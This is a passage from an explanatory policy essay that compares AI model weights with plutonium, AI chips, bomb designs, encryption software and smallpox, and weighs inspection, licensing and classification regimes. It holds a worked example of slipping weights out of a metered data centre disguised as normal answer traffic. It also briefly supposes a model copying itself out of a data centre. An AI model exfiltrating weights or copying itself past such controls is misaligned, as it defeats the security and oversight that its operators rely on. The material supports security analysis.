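Forethought calls the plan a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". It also concedes that more members could make security harder. Its historical case, Intelsat, shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of an important technology for its own benefit. But Intelsat's satellites, unlike model weights, could not be copied and carried off, and the armed forces kept separate systems. If armed forces also kept their own AI models, the project would not have the monopoly that Forethought wants.

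### Keeping weights in a few inspected buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest the less ambitious step of keeping the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a handful of others. Foreign inspectors would check that security was good enough to keep the weights there, and would then know where every copy of the model was running. This resembles ordinary IAEA inspection more than deposit, because the owner still holds the stock and uses it.

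The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the top level of RAND's scale, already provides a fairly detailed design for such a building. It puts everything that needs direct access to the weights into a "weight enclave". Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only authorised software and has a limit on outgoing data. Enclaves may not connect to each other over a network, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection. A developer that trains one model across several sites would find this very restrictive.

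An inspector could meter the outgoing cable without seeing the weights, but this would not be enough. The 400 servers in the earlier example normally send out answers at about 128 megabits per second. If someone replaced those answers with pieces of the model, all 1,561 GB of Kimi K3 could be copied out in 27 hours while the meter showed normal traffic. The inspector would also need to know that only the authorised software was running, which again depends on trustworthy chips.

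Scher and Thiergart recognise that the security must withstand insiders working for the country that operates the site. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate one to five years of work. Two years later, Anthropic still says it can't stop sophisticated insiders, so the longer end of that range looks more realistic. Scher and Thiergart also doubt the alternative of sending encrypted weights to approved chips, because those chips may not be secure enough.

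Inspected confinement is still the more practical plan. Governments could begin with guards, cameras and searches, which already exist, and add better chips later. It would also restrict the owner less, since the owner could keep running its model without anyone's permission.

### Who would refuse

Developers would have commercial reasons to object. In 1982, owners of civil plutonium would not give up control of it even though it was earning them very little, and AI developers would have far more income to lose. In the 1990s, governments would not even declare their stocks of enriched uranium, because it had a market price, and in this respect weights are more like that uranium than like plutonium in a vault. Developers do have some reason to want the hardware, though, because confidential computing would let them run closed models on customers' machines without giving up the weights, as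 Gekker and colleagues point out.

Governments would worry more about secrecy. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a building is secure also learns a lot about how to break into it. If the building is also used for military work, the host will probably refuse entry altogether. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites for this reason, but that doesn't help when a government wants to use the model itself for military planning.

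A government that relied on a jointly held model would also depend on its partners' votes. Under Forethought's rule, four of the nine founders could keep the model locked, even while a fifth was under cyberattack. Countries outside the founding group would have even less say. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and it excludes China because it presumes the United States would refuse. China would have little reason to stop training its own models in return for a minority stake, and developing countries objected to far milder terms in 1982.

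Most of these objections are weaker for a model that nobody is using. Such a model resembles the excess material covered by Article XII.A.5. A developer that keeps a dangerous model after retiring it could encrypt the weights, split the key among five institutions in different countries, and let any three of them open the file for an agreed purpose. The institutions would still have to trust that the developer had kept no other copy.

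## Would another comparison fit model weights better?

Because weights can be copied and plutonium can't, some writers compare AI chips to fissile material instead, and others look for precedents outside nuclear technology. Each comparison suggests a different policy.

### Chips as the fissile material

Hinton compares the trained model to fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the earlier step, training the model, to enriching uranium. An AI chip is then like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that raises the share of uranium-235, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

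They focus on chips because governments can control them more easily than data, algorithms or models. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a seller can refuse to supply. Few companies can make them, and some steps in their production depend on a single company. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A large training run is also hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice:

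- One chip would need about 8,000 years.
- Finishing in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips.
- In servers that draw 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, they use about 36 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale. The chips could also help prove where they are by answering signals from computers at known locations. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 300 km away.

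The most complete plan of this kind is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also allow chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) only at monitored sites.

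Smuggling is one weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price above, that is about 5,000 chips. Running together, they would exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six days.

A bigger weakness is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at about the same speed, so the treaty would let anyone keep 16 of them, enough to run Kimi K3. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing models, so the allowance is partly deliberate, but a thief could also use it to run stolen weights.

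Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which lets someone with moderate skills skip the training that chip controls are meant to prevent. They also expect better algorithms to weaken chip controls over time, because training an equally good model will take fewer chips. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has no comparable downward trend.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat weights separately, as secrets. They would protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees but think keeping out a superpower is implausible. The security needed for that would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and they say Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They think publishing a dangerous model may be much worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because publication also gives it to terrorists.

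Comparing chips to fissile material gives a good reason to license and track chips. Doing so would slow the training of new models but would do little about a model that already exists.

### Critics of any nuclear comparison

Klyman and Piliero think AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, partly because so many organisations develop AI. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two, so an agreement among a few governments would not cover most AI development.

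Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz give three reasons against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear technology has few uses. Suppliers can't withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold plutonium, because smugglers move chips and Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones. Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

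Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that inspectors can expose secret nuclear work by finding tiny traces of material, but can't do the same with software. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

France fuels reactors with plutonium from reprocessing, although Klyman and Piliero describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. Defenders of the comparison can therefore reasonably argue that governments have spent decades regulating a material with both peaceful and military uses. But few companies need plutonium, while strict rules for all model weights would affect much of the economy. Defenders would do better to propose strict rules only for models that tests show to have dangerous abilities.

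Kahn and Horowitz's point about gradual value is persuasive for competition between states, but less so for small groups, which may care mainly about whether a model can finish a particular job. For them, a small improvement can make an attack possible. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally took full control of a program, which its predecessor never did.

Afina and Lewis's doubt about catastrophic risk is also weaker than in 2023, because a free model can now build working attacks on a popular browser. Such attacks are far from a threat to human survival, but a government can want to protect weights without first deciding whether AI poses such a threat. Defenders of the comparison have no comparable answer to the point about traces, at least for copied files.

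In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and concludes that it can help even where the two technologies differ. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which mistakes to avoid. The failed Baruch Plan, for instance, is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that weights resemble plutonium, because Hatz also counts differences between the technologies as useful lessons.

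The critics prefer other approaches to regulation. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. The AI Frontiers article favours standards bodies like the one for civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero would focus on conduct, citing a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

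These proposals suit AI's many ordinary uses, but they don't remove the need to guard weights. An FDA for AI could refuse to approve a dangerous model, but that would do little to prevent its use if someone leaked the file. Criminals aren't party to rules of conduct, which also depend on governments keeping their word. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge.

### Secret bomb designs

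Model weights are information, so the closest nuclear counterpart may be the design of a bomb. American law has a special category for such knowledge, called "restricted data". As the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out, it covers all information about three subjects, except what the government has declassified:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium
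- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information normally becomes secret only when officials decide to classify it. But restricted data is "born secret", as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*. It is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working alone from public sources.

Keeping nuclear knowledge secret has sometimes worked. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how scientists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

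Later attempts were less successful. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had used public documents and interviews. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article.

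Neither case gave anyone a bomb, because someone with a design still has to understand it, obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and build the device. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that countries with access to design information have often failed to build one. Someone with model weights can run them on a computer without understanding how they work, and even the developer doesn't fully understand them.

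Secrecy therefore matters more for weights than for bomb designs. Someone who obtains a leaked bomb design still needs plutonium, which is tightly controlled, while someone who obtains a leaked hacking model may need only the money to rent chips.

American law may also make weights easier to restrict. Courts rarely let the government ban a publication in advance, and Mark and Scher say the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, weights are easier to restrict for the same reason they are more dangerous than a design, which is that a computer can use them without anyone reading them.

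Zhang and Henderson argue that existing law may already apply to some open-weight models. If users could get restricted data out of a model, the weights might be born secret. With a closed model, filters could block the information, so perhaps only the model's answers would be treated as restricted data. But restricted data covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover hacking or biology.

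This comparison implies classifying model weights, with security clearances for staff and criminal penalties for leaks. Scher and colleagues cite restricted data as a precedent for limiting AI research as well. The main drawback is that outside researchers could no longer examine the models or check a developer's claims about them.

### Encryption software

Until the 1990s American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke such a key in eight days by trying combinations on about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many combinations, far too many to try.

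The controls did little to keep strong encryption from spreading. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. To export a later version legally, its supporters printed the code as a book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales for no benefit, and in January 2000 the government largely gave up the controls, allowing exports of most products after a single technical review.

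Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, also challenged the controls in court, suing for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that his source code, the version people write and read, was protected speech. Mark and Scher note that the court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs, and they think weights are more like object code. The ruling never became binding, so the question is still open in American law.

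Weights share several features that made encryption hard to control: copying costs almost nothing, foreign companies offer substitutes, and honest customers want the product. After the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the law firm Paul Weiss cautioned that acting after a release won't always work, particularly for open models.

But encryption software mainly protects people, and online banking and shopping depend on it. Its spread made wiretapping harder for police and spies and helped criminals hide, but it didn't give them a way to attack. A model that is good at hacking, by contrast, can find flaws that defenders can fix or attackers can exploit, so giving away copies doesn't reliably make everyone safer.

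Encryption software is also far easier to recreate than a frontier model. A good programmer can write a working program from a published method in days. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of expertise, so withholding its weights delays other people for longer.

If weights are like encryption software, governments should mostly let them spread and put their effort into defence. That policy is sensible when an equally capable model is already free to download, but it would be reckless for the first model that could help an amateur start an epidemic.

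### Smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The main form of the disease had killed about three in ten people who caught it. Laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and today WHO authorises only two sites to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO inspectors visit both.

Smallpox has no "significant quantity", because a laboratory can grow any amount of virus from one sample. A thief could take a trace and leave the stock looking complete. Hidden samples are also hard to find. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a government cold room in Maryland found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests found live virus in two of them. The official list of two sites had been wrong for some thirty years without anyone noticing.

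Destroying every sample would not remove the threat for good, because scientists can rebuild viruses of this family. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had used commercially ordered DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that isn't known to harm people, for about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, so a skilled team could probably recreate it too. WHO tries to prevent this by forbidding laboratories outside the two sites from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome.

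WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus. Some scientists want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, while others think any benefit is too small to justify the risk of an escape. AI developers face a similar choice over dangerous models they have retired.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a related comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. They note that, unlike most weapons, these can multiply. They want governments to agree that nobody will publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

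A virus spreads from person to person without anyone deciding to spread it, and it could return to infect the attacker's own country. A file normally spreads only when someone copies it, although a model that could copy itself out of a data centre would narrow this difference.

The political difference is larger. Laboratories lost little by giving up smallpox samples because hardly anyone needed them. A frontier model would be nearly as easy to give up only if its developer didn't sell it.

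For such a model, the smallpox precedent suggests keeping the weights at a few authorised sites with regular inspections, and deciding whether to keep them at all. WHO also limits who may hold smallpox DNA, to control whether the virus can be made again. Governments could similarly limit the training of new models with the same dangerous ability.

### Scoring the comparisons

The table gives 2 points where something closely resembles weights, 1 where it partly does, and 0 where it doesn't. The scores are rough judgements.

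| Property | Model weights | Plutonium | Chips | Bomb designs | Encryption software | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Free and exact | Impossible (0) | Impossible (0) | Free (2) | Free and exact (2) | Needs a laboratory (1) |
| Detecting a hidden stock | Very hard | Possible at close range (0) | Easy only for large sites (1) | Very hard (2) | Very hard (2) | Very hard (2) |
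| Ageing | File lasts, but rivals overtake it | Lasts for millennia (1) | Wear out and fall behind (1) | Still work after decades (1) | File lasts, but faster computers weaken it (2) | Lasts for decades when frozen (1) |
| Scarce complement | Chips, available to rent | Rest of the bomb (1) | A model, often free (1) | Plutonium or enriched uranium (0) | None (1) | None, once it spreads (1) |
| Making it anew | Costly, but getting cheaper | Needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant (1) | Few companies can (1) | A student came close (1) | Easy (0) | Needs experts, but getting cheaper (2) |
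| Civil value | Very high | Low (0) | Very high (2) | Almost none (0) | Very high (2) | Some research (0) |
| Total out of 12 | | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Plutonium comes last, but it resembles weights mostly in how much work it saves whoever obtains it, and none of these rows measures that. Encryption software comes first. A high score means that governments would find weights hard to control for the same reasons as the item they are compared with. It doesn't mean that weights would be safe to release, because the rows don't measure danger either.

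The ranking also depends on the model. Civil value matters little for a model too dangerous to sell, and without the civil value row, encryption software and smallpox virus tie at 7. A government could reasonably treat most models like encryption software and keep the smallpox rules for the few that could cause mass deaths. It would have to test each model before release to know which rules should apply.
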